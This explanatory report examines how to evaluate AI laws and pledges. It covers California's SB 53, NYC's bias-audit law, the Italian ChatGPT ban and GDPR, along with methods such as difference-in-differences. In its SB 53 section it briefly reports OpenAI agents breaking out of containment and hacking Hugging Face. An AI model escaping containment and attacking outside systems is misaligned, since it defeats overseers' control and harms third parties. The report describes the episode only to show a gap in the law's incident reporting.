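# Evaluating AI policy: whether measures against AI risk work, and the politics of measuring them

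## What does it mean for an AI policy to work?

AI policy evaluation is the attempt to find out whether laws, regulations and official pledges about artificial intelligence achieve what their makers intended. The field is new because most binding rules written specifically for AI date from the 2020s, but their number is growing quickly. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Public debate is mostly about whether to pass these laws, which is a separate and easier question than whether they do any good afterwards.

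A policy, in what follows, is any deliberate intervention by a government, or a pledge made to one, whose purpose is to change how people build or use AI. Six policies come up again and again:

- California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It requires the largest of them to publish safety documents and to report serious incidents to the state.
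- The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring, and on the most capable general-purpose models. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed parts of it.
- New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions. Employers who use such software must get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify candidates.
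- US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told federal agencies to develop standards for AI and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, required "reasonable care" against discrimination from companies whose AI systems help decide such things as who gets a job or a loan. The state postponed the Act's duties and then, in 2026, repealed it.
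- The US chip export controls, in place since October 2022, restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Their stated purpose is to keep advanced computing from strengthening China's military.

Suppose a city passes a law to reduce discrimination in hiring. The outcome is the change in harm or risk that the city hopes to bring about, here fewer people rejected for their race or sex. Officials cannot watch every hiring decision, so they might count published bias audits instead. That count is a metric, a quantity by which people judge a policy or decide whom it covers. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for something that nobody can measure directly. A hundred published audits could accompany a fall in discrimination or no change at all. Even if discrimination fell, the law might not be the reason, since employers could have dropped a biased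 tool after a lawsuit or a bad news story. Evaluators therefore need to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same city without the law. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it.

### From a rule to an outcome

An AI rule reduces harm through a series of steps. A legislature writes the rule, and an agency or a court enforces it, or credibly could. Companies then comply, meaning they do what the rule asks, whether or not that reduces harm. If the rule works, complying changes how they build or use AI, and that change reduces harm. Any of these steps can fail, and people who look only at the earlier steps can easily miss the failure.

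SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company states how it will test its models for catastrophic dangers, what result would count as alarming, and what it will then do. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a large developer must write a framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it on its website.

A law's wording can limit what it achieves. The statute defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a compute threshold) and that, with its affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. Only companies that meet this definition must publish a framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the law lets these companies choose their own standards and methods, then binds them to whatever they chose. A company that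 promises little can therefore comply easily. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

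SB 53's separate duty to report incidents already has a known gap. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that the state said the episode did not meet the law's reporting threshold. On that reading, OpenAI could have complied fully with the law without reporting the hack.

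Enforcement depends on somebody noticing a breach. California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and the law firm ZwillGen has warned developers that they may now face civil liability for misleading statements in their disclosures. But to catch a company departing from its framework, an official has to know what the company has currently committed to, and companies keep revising these documents. SB 53 gives a company thirty days to publish a modified framework with a justification, but doesn't require a list of what changed.

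*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies revise their frameworks without identifying what changed. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, and checked whether the company's own account of each revision would tell a reader that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of the material changes, it would not. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention counts. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left weakenings unidentified more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the material independently of Zhu. Whatever the exact percentages, regulators face the practical difficulty that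 a company can explain why its framework changed without revealing which commitments it dropped.

Even compliance can be hard to check from outside, though it looks like the easiest step because anyone can see whether a framework is on a company's website. Zhu found that the changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework listed the changes across four versions, issued from December 2025 to July 2026, but that Anthropic had taken the first three versions off its site, so outsiders couldn't verify the changes. The duty to follow the framework is harder still to check, because most of the relevant conduct happens inside the company.

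Even if every company publishes its framework and sticks to it, the law may have changed nothing. The bill's own findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset that pairs rules with real cases, state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the writing and publishing of frameworks, although not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same pattern across US states, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Compliance with such a law will be high from the first day. Any effect would show up among companies that used to disclose less, or in promises that a company would have dropped without the law.

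The remaining step is from changed practice to reduced harm. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft calls transparency "the means of ensuring safety and accountability", presumably because a company will take more care once customers, journalists and courts can hold it to its published commitments. This hypothesis about how executives respond to publicity could be right and the law could still fail, for instance if the tests in the frameworks miss the danger. The hypothesis is also very hard to check against events, because catastrophes are rare and most people would have expected a year without one even without the law.

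### Different aims, different verdicts

SB 53 also has a more immediate aim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators, who risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. According to the paper, the law eases this dilemma by generating evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. By that standard, SB 53 could succeed without preventing any accidents, provided that the disclosures are informative and somebody uses them.

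Whether an AI policy works depends on its aim, and few AI laws have only one. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms that concern legislators into six groups: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic damage from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Acting against one harm can have drawbacks elsewhere. For example, restricting biased hiring software may return the decision to human managers, who have their own biases, and it gives up whatever speed or accuracy the software offered. Even a single aim can be defined in conflicting ways. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible, so the same hiring tool can meet one definition and fail another.

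Whether a policy protects people's rights is a separate question from whether it makes them safer. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, rates the state's record as strong on what the government has produced but weak on what residents can do with it. An agency can meet all its internal duties without the person affected ever learning that AI was involved, and a government can add laws, inventories and oversight teams without giving anyone a right they can invoke.

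Other people judge AI laws by how much they hinder innovation. Governor Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes its successor, SB 53, as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Someone who wanted to spare companies expense could say that a law that mostly writes down existing practice has worked, while someone who wanted companies to behave differently would object to it for the same reason. The chip export controls are also judged by national advantage. They could slow Chinese developers, reduce American chipmakers' sales and leave the world's overall risk from AI about where it was. Two people could agree on all of those facts and still disagree about whether the controls had succeeded. Better data won't settle that disagreement, because which aim should count is a political question.

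### Testing a model and testing a policy

The word "evaluation" is confusing in this field because AI researchers already use it for something else. In machine learning, according to *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), it has conventionally meant benchmarking, which is running a model on a standard set of tasks and scoring the answers. In a related practice, red-teaming, testers attack a model to expose its flaws. As an example, the paper cites a 2023 RAND study of planning for biological attacks, which found that help from a language model made the plans no more viable than internet access alone did.

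That finding concerns the models of 2023 and is no evidence either way on whether a government order to run such tests makes an attack less likely. To learn that, an evaluator would have to know what developers did with the results and what they would have done without the order. Testing a model is easy to confuse with evaluating a policy because so many AI policies consist of orders to test models. Executive Order 14110 required developers to hand over red-team results, and it could have produced many model evaluations without anyone evaluating the order itself. American law has a separate tradition of assessing government programmes, in statutes such as the Government Performance and Results Act and the Evidence Act. Ho and colleagues want to apply that tradition to the AI systems that agencies buy and run.

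Policy evaluation also depends on timing. Before adoption, an evaluator can only forecast effects and inspect the design, while after adoption they can also examine what happened. Some evaluations of laws already in force still look only at design. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) use official documents to compare seven countries and the European Union on whether the rules govern serious risks, whether institutions have the means to carry them out, and what protection affected people get. A good result means that the rules could produce the intended outcomes. Finding out whether they did requires data on outcomes, preferably including data from before the law took effect, which someone has to plan to collect in time.

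### How often governments check

Governments have seldom evaluated their AI programmes, judging by what they report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD keeps an online database of national AI policies, OECD.AI, which relies largely on government submissions. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University reviewed it in *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI. On 25 August 2022 the database listed 814 initiatives from 61 countries and the European Union, or 780 after excluding 30 blank entries and four duplicates. Governments described 48 of the 780 as evaluated.

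Aaronson then looked for the 48 evaluations and found four, or 0.49% of the 814 entries. Three more documents were labelled as evaluations but had no stated method, and she classed them as in progress. Of the other 41 entries, 27 had no link and eight led to reports that described a programme without examining whether it had met its objectives. Three led to error pages, two to government sites where the evaluation was missing, and one to a document she could not translate. She judged the four evaluations useful and credible but not completely independent.

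OECD staff objected that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020 and that it might be too early to evaluate them. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes were decades old. The 0.49% figure also covers only what governments posted on one website, and the officials who supply the entries often lack complete information from their own agencies, so the count surely missed some evaluations. The database listed 174 strategies and 134 funded initiatives but only 56 laws and regulations, so the figure mainly describes efforts to promote AI.

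The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides the closest newer figure. It draws on a survey of all 27 EU member states between July and October 2024, in which more than half reported having evaluated their national AI strategy, though relatively few had published the results. This doesn't show a rise from Aaronson's 0.49%, because the survey relied on governments' own reports about one national strategy per country, while she counted individual programmes and looked for the evaluation documents.

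The evaluations the OECD describes also vary a good deal in depth. France's Court of Auditors carried out an external review of the research part of the French strategy in 2023. Austria's monitoring records that the government had completed 55 of 65 measures, but it doesn't estimate what those measures changed. Fewer than half of the member states had well-defined performance indicators for their strategies. Where countries borrow an indicator from the EU's wider digital targets, it is usually the share of businesses that use AI.

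## How can an evaluator tell what a policy caused?

Economists have long had to estimate what would have happened without a minimum wage, school reform or pollution rule. They usually compare the people, companies or places the policy affected with others it did not affect.

### Difference-in-differences

The most widely used of these methods is difference-in-differences. In an invented example, one country passes an AI safety law and a similar country does not, and both count the incidents per million users in which an AI product harms somebody.

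| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the law | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Country without the law | 38 | 60 | +22 |

Anyone who looked only at the first country would conclude that the law had failed, since incidents rose by a quarter. But they rose by much more where there was no law. The method subtracts one change from the other:

estimated effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without the law)

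= (50 − 40) − (60 − 38) = 10 − 22 = −12

The evaluator assumes that without the law, incidents in the first country would also have risen by 22, from 40 to 62. They rose only to 50, so the evaluator credits the law with preventing 12 incidents per million users.

With data on many users or companies over many dates, researchers do the same subtraction with a regression:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β × D(i,t) + error

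Here Y is the outcome for company i on date t, a(i) accounts for permanent differences between companies, and b(t) accounts for whatever affected all of them on that date. D equals 1 for companies under the law once it is in force and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect.

The calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the law, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both places. The starting levels can differ, but the evaluator has to decide whether to assume equal changes in number or in percentage. If incidents would have risen by the same percentage in both countries, rather than by the same number, the first country would have reached about 63 and the estimated effect would be −13. The two estimates are close here because the countries started at similar levels. They can be very different when one country starts with five times as many incidents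 as the other.

Nobody can test parallel trends directly, because the assumption is about events that never happened. Researchers instead look for signs that it is false. They check whether the two groups' outcomes moved together before the law. In placebo tests, they pretend the law began a year earlier, or look at an outcome it could not have affected, and check that the method finds no effect. They also drop comparison countries one at a time to see whether the estimate depends on any one of them. An estimate can pass all these tests and still be wrong, for example if a popular new chatbot launches in only one of the countries a month after the law begins.

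### Other ways to estimate the counterfactual

When no single country is a good match, a researcher can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several countries, perhaps 60% Canada and 40% Britain. The researcher chooses weights that make the average closely track the regulated country before the law. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, the researcher repeats the analysis for each comparison country and sees how often an equally large gap appears where there was no law. In AI policy, this would require several years of incident data, counted the same way in many places, and enough places without a similar law, which are becoming fewer as more governments legislate.

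An interrupted time series needs no comparison group. The researcher extends the trend from before the law and checks whether the level or slope changed when the law took effect. This requires many earlier observations and no other important event around the same date. Incident reports to the state under California's SB 53, for example, began with the law itself, so they provide no earlier observations.

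Evaluators can also compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. SB 53, for example, has a revenue threshold of $500 million. A company that took in $510 million is probably much like one that took in $490 million, so a sharp difference in their safety practices would suggest that the law caused it. The method requires many companies near the threshold, and AI has very few. It also fails if companies choose which side of the threshold they are on, as they could with a compute threshold by training a model just under it. Even a good estimate would apply only to companies near the threshold, and would be of little use for judging the law's effect on the largest ones.

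The most convincing evidence would come from randomised enforcement. An agency that can inspect only 200 of 2,000 employers could choose the 200 at random, then compare outcomes for job applicants at inspected and uninspected firms. Random selection makes the groups alike on average, so the researcher needn't assume parallel trends. The agency would need legal authority to select firms this way, and it would have to collect outcomes from the firms it didn't inspect. This could work for New York City's law on hiring software, which covers many employers, but it would measure only the effect of an inspection. If uninspected employers also behave better because they fear being next, the comparison would miss that part of the law's effect.

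### Obstacles in AI policy

A law aimed at frontier developers may cover only a handful of companies. Suppose it covers one of five similar companies. If the law had no effect, that company would still show the largest improvement one time in five by chance, so even a clear improvement would be weak evidence that the law worked. In practice the comparison is worse, because a law that covers every large developer leaves only smaller companies to compare them with. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, there may be no events to compare.

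Companies may also apply one country's rules everywhere, since running two versions of a product is expensive. In the invented example, suppose the developers adopted the law's safeguards worldwide and prevented 12 incidents per million users in both countries. Incidents in the country without the law would have risen from 38 to 48 per million users instead of to 60, and the estimate would be (50 − 40) − (48 − 38) = 0. The evaluator would report no effect even though the law had prevented incidents in both countries.

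Changes made before a law takes effect distort the estimate in a similar way. If companies began to comply a year early and had cut incidents from 40 to 34 by the time of the "before" reading, the estimate would be (50 − 34) − (60 − 38) = −6, half the true effect. Early compliance also makes the check on earlier trends ambiguous. If the two groups diverge before the start date, companies may have been preparing for the law, or the groups may never have been comparable, and the evaluator can't tell which from the numbers alone.

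The technology may also change a great deal between the "before" and "after" measurements. If a new model reaches both countries at once, its effect cancels out, but if it spreads faster in one of them, it distorts the comparison. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, make the wider point that regulations usually change alongside economic or political shifts, and that their effects may take years to appear.

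### Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

One AI policy, Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, came close to avoiding all of these problems. On 20 March OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after finding a flaw that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, then ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, saying among other things that it had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March and restored access on 28 April. The order came without warning and lasted only four weeks, so there was little time for early compliance or for the technology to change. It also affected many users in Italy but not those in neighbouring countries.

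Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) released *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* within three weeks of the ban. It followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria and France. It concluded that the ban had cut Italian developers' output by around 50% for two business days. Output here means software releases, which are rare. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and no measure changed significantly for users who listed no organisation.

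Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a very different conclusion. They used over 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and compared the Monday to Thursday before the ban with the Monday to Thursday after it. They found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers, those whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10% *more* likely to show any productive activity for two business days, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that the novices were slow to detect, though they can't rule out that it was simply a distraction.

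The 2024 paper has better checks. The two groups showed no significant difference in trend before the ban, and tests that pretended the ban had happened a week earlier or in the week before Easter 2022 found no comparable effect. But the trend check used only four days of data, so it could detect only large differences. The margins of error also treat each user as independent evidence, though other events in Italy that week could have affected all the users there. With one country under the ban and three for comparison, the real uncertainty is probably larger than the published margins.

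A third study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. Studies of the same event have therefore found a halving of one kind of output, no overall effect and a moderate fall. The results differ partly because the studies defined output differently and counted different people. The disagreement is still a good reason not to rely on any single estimate, even for a policy this convenient to study.

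Many Italians also evaded the ban. The simplest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a form of synthetic control, with other EU countries as the pool, to estimate how much evasion the ban caused. On the first working day, Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points higher in Italy than the method predicted, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of a hard-to-block entry point to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%.

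Evasion usually pulls an estimate towards zero, because some people counted as cut off still have the tool. *Beyond Code* therefore used only the first week of the ban for its 8.7% estimate, but this can help only partly, since searches for VPNs jumped immediately. Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that evasion makes their 2024 results a lower bound, which is plausible for people who evaded the ban easily. But their first paper attributed the fall in releases to the time programmers spent getting around the ban. If that is right, the estimate combines the effect of losing ChatGPT with the effect of spending time to regain access.

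Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied share prices in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. They ranked Italian listed companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist, and matched them with European companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. The more exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than the less exposed ones during the ban, but the researchers found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole. The exposed firms did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. A four-week outage is unlikely to cost a company 9% of its value, so investors may have been reacting to uncertainty about data privacy rules, which Bertomeu and colleagues suggest as a reason the firms did not recover.

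The published version of this work, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. It compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so differences between the companies can't explain the results. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts relative to the foreign analysts. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign of a less efficient market.

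None of these studies can show whether the ban made anyone safer, and none was designed to. The Garante wanted to protect personal data, while the researchers measured code, share prices and forecasts, mainly to learn what ChatGPT was worth to its users. An evaluation of the order would have to measure whether fewer people had their data exposed or used without a legal basis, and whether fewer young children used the service. Before access returned, OpenAI added age checks meant to keep out children under 13 and let people object to the use of their data in training. The order very probably caused those changes. But the announcement of the reopening described new rights for European users generally, so a comparison of Italy with France might well have found no difference.

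### Costs are easier to estimate than benefits

The same imbalance appears in a much larger body of research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that was the basis for the Italian order. The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. It also applies to companies outside the EU that sell to people there, and fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue, which gives multinationals a reason to comply everywhere.

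Arguments about AI regulation often cite an estimate that the GDPR cut exposed companies' profits by 8% on average. The estimate comes from *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), an Oxford working paper that covered companies in 61 countries and 34 industries. Because the law affected companies around the world, the researchers couldn't just compare Europe with everywhere else. They instead measured exposure by the share of each industry's output in each country that went to the EU in 2010. If the GDPR hurt profits, profits should have fallen more after 2018 in the industries that sold more to Europe. The paper also estimated that exposed companies' sales fell by 2% on average. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while large technology companies showed no significant loss.

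The 8% looks high. It is the estimated effect at the average level of exposure, and the industries in the sample sold an average of only 6.5% of their output to the EU. If European sales were about as profitable as other sales, a typical firm would have lost more than all its European profit. That could happen if complying meant rebuilding systems for the whole company, but readers have reason to be cautious about the estimate.

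The published version, Frey and Presidente's *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024), no longer reports the 8%. It excludes EU companies from the main sample because other changes in the European economy would also have affected them, and it counts only sales to consumers, whose data the law protects. Across the remaining 31 countries, the researchers found no significant average effect on profits or sales. Technology firms with high exposure to European consumers had profits about 2.1% lower, with no significant change in sales. In a separate check of mining and manufacturing, where they expected the law to matter less, the researchers found no significant effect. They do not claim that the law caused the 2.1% difference, because exposure to the EU may be correlated with something they didn't observe.

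Profits at these technology firms had already begun to fall in 2017, before enforcement. Frey and Presidente reasonably attribute this to companies preparing for the law, but the same pattern would appear if the groups had started to diverge for another reason. The effect was no longer significant from 2019, which suggests a one-off cost of adjustment. However, the data for 2019 are thinner, and there are almost none for 2020.

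Vinals Musquera and Brennen still cited the earlier figure of 8% in a Brookings commentary in April 2026, two years after the published paper had replaced it. They did, however, warn against generalising from the GDPR to other technology laws.

The 2.1% estimate leaves out any benefits to consumers. Frey and Presidente acknowledge that the law may have brought offsetting benefits of this kind, and they take no position on whether it was worthwhile overall. Johnson (2023) reviewed the literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and found that most studies documented harms to firms. The review reports some objective improvements in privacy, but Johnson calls the effect on consumers' welfare "elusive".

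The costs are easier to measure than the benefits, which does not mean they are larger. Companies calculate their profits in money every year, and commercial databases hold the figures from long before the law, but nobody keeps comparable accounts of how much privacy people have. The benefits are also spread thinly over hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would never notice that a company had declined to sell their data.

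A law can also change the measurements an evaluator would use. After the GDPR, websites could record only the visitors who consented, so a fall in recorded traffic might mean fewer visits or fewer people agreeing to be counted. European authorities received 121,165 notifications of data breaches between January 2020 and January 2021, up 19% on the year before. Security may have worsened, or companies may have become better at reporting breaches. Reports of AI incidents will be ambiguous in the same way.

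Sometimes one finding can count both for and against a policy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Demirer and colleagues, which found that the GDPR cut firms' data storage by 26% but raised their production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6%. Economists tend to list the fall in storage as a burden on business, but someone worried about privacy might see it as what the law was meant to achieve.

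### Planning a test before the law begins

Most of these studies began after the policy did and had to use existing data. Darapaneni and colleagues propose to avoid this problem when studying India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, a privacy law passed in 2023 whose main duties begin in stages over 2026 and 2027. They wrote before those duties applied in full, so researchers still had time to choose their comparisons and collect baseline data. The book sets out seven research questions and a method for each.

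The book proposes using difference-in-differences to measure the effect on companies. Researchers would compare the profitability of Indian firms with that of similar firms in countries whose rules did not change, before and after each stage. Years of accounts from before the Act would let them check whether profitability in the two groups had followed parallel trends. The book also suggests registering the study publicly before the main duties begin in May 2027, to stop researchers from trying several methods and publishing the most striking result.

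The Act lets the government place extra duties, including a yearly independent audit, on organisations it designates as "significant". Darapaneni and colleagues want to compare companies just above and just below the line for designation. This would work if the government used a numerical threshold, such as a number of users, and enough companies fell close to it, but not if officials chose the companies at their own discretion. To estimate the effect on foreign investment, the book suggests comparing India with a synthetic India built from countries that have no comprehensive privacy law.

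The proposal comes with two warnings. The first is that the law is arriving just as generative AI and AI agents spread through Indian business, so the comparison firms must have adopted the technology at a similar pace without facing the new rules. If they adopted it more slowly, evaluators would mistake the effects of AI for effects of the law. The second is that studying only company accounts would repeat the imbalance of the GDPR research, because the most important effects fall on people who don't appear in those accounts.

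Early compliance could be a problem here as well. Indian companies have known about the Act since 2023, so a baseline from 2025 or 2026 might already include some of its effects and should start earlier. The proposed measures of benefit also need care. One is the number of data breaches in figures from India's national cyber-security agency, which may rise simply because companies under closer supervision report more of them.

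A smaller part of the plan avoids most of these difficulties. Researchers would work with a company to show its users different consent screens at random, then measure how many agreed and how many understood what they had agreed to. The government could learn fairly quickly from such an experiment whether informed consent, one of the Act's central tools, works as intended, though not what the whole Act achieved. A legislature could require trials of this kind in the law itself.

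## Do companies and agencies do what AI rules and pledges ask?

Checking whether people follow a rule should be easier than measuring its effects, because an evaluator doesn't have to estimate what would have happened without the rule. The evaluator only needs to know whom the rule covers and what they did, but for most AI policies, outsiders have had trouble learning either.

Researchers have studied compliance most fully for Local Law 144, New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software and notices to candidates.

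### Null compliance in New York

In autumn 2023, a few months after the city began to enforce the law, 155 Cornell students looked for the audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the employers had no openings in the city at the time, but the results were similar among the 267 that did, with 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

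The law leaves employers to decide whether it covers them, so we can't conclude that about 95% of the employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35% and a work sample 25%, so the law applies. The other gives the score 35%, the interview 40% and the work sample 25%, so the law doesn't apply, although the software and any bias in it are identical. An applicant can't see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's reading of it.

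Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might turn up nothing:

- The employer uses no automated hiring tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It uses one and has decided that the law doesn't cover it.
- It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results.
- It has an audit and keeps it private to reduce its legal risk.
- It has an audit but sends the notice to candidates by email or post.
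- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Outsiders cannot distinguish the first of these, which is legal, from the fifth, which is a violation. The researchers use the term null compliance for when nobody outside the company can tell whether documents are missing because the company did no audit, broke a rule or had no duty to comply. The 5% of employers with a visible audit is therefore not a compliance rate. Calculating one requires the number of employers the law covers, which nobody has.

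Some employers may have published no audit because the law led them not to use automated tools. When the researchers wrote to employers to check what the students had found, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. The law had apparently changed that company's behaviour, but a count of published audits would not distinguish it from an employer that ignored the law.

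The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers send only to people who apply.

### What the published audits leave out

The audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

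impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a convention called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might face a lawsuit under others.

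The audits that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. This is limited reassurance, because employers do not publish every audit. For a companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, including auditors. Some of the auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients with a tool covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

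An employer with a bad audit result may hide it, choosing to risk a fine rather than a discrimination case. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that, before their study began, had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8. They couldn't find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

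A much longer search confirmed how little employers had published. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between these percentages isn't a violation rate either. The city keeps no public collection of audits. Some employers and auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, so checking whether a tool had become fairer required a saved copy of the earlier audit.

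Gerchick and colleagues also found that many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and concluded that the audited tools could often be in violation of the four-fifths rule once the missing data are taken into account. In the example above, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 50 of 150 women, and the ratio falls from the published 0.8 to 0.67, a clear failure of the rule. If they were all men, the ratio rises to 1, meaning the tool advanced women and men at the same rate.

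For tools that score candidates, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median. But few employers interview half of their applicants. If a company interviews only the top 5%, men and women could score above the median equally often while nearly all the interviews go to men, and even an accurate audit would miss that discrimination.

Some of these faults come from how the city wrote the law. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. The law also makes employers responsible for getting an audit, partly because the software vendors are often outside the city's jurisdiction. But the vendors often hold the data, and auditors described great difficulty getting it from them and from employers. Groves and colleagues' interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate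 auditor. Their experience comes from the law's first months, and not every auditor with a published audit agreed to an interview.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and has mostly waited for complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, the period the state later audited. This low number is weak evidence that employers comply, because few applicants know that a tool has scored them and even fewer could tell whether the law covers it.

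Even people who wanted to complain had trouble doing so. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published its review of the department's work in December 2025. The auditors made test calls about automated hiring tools to 311, the city's information line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells services connected with the bias audits the law requires, so they have some interest in stricter enforcement.

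The Comptroller's staff then repeated one of the department's own checks. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department had not used its own formal investigation procedure or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

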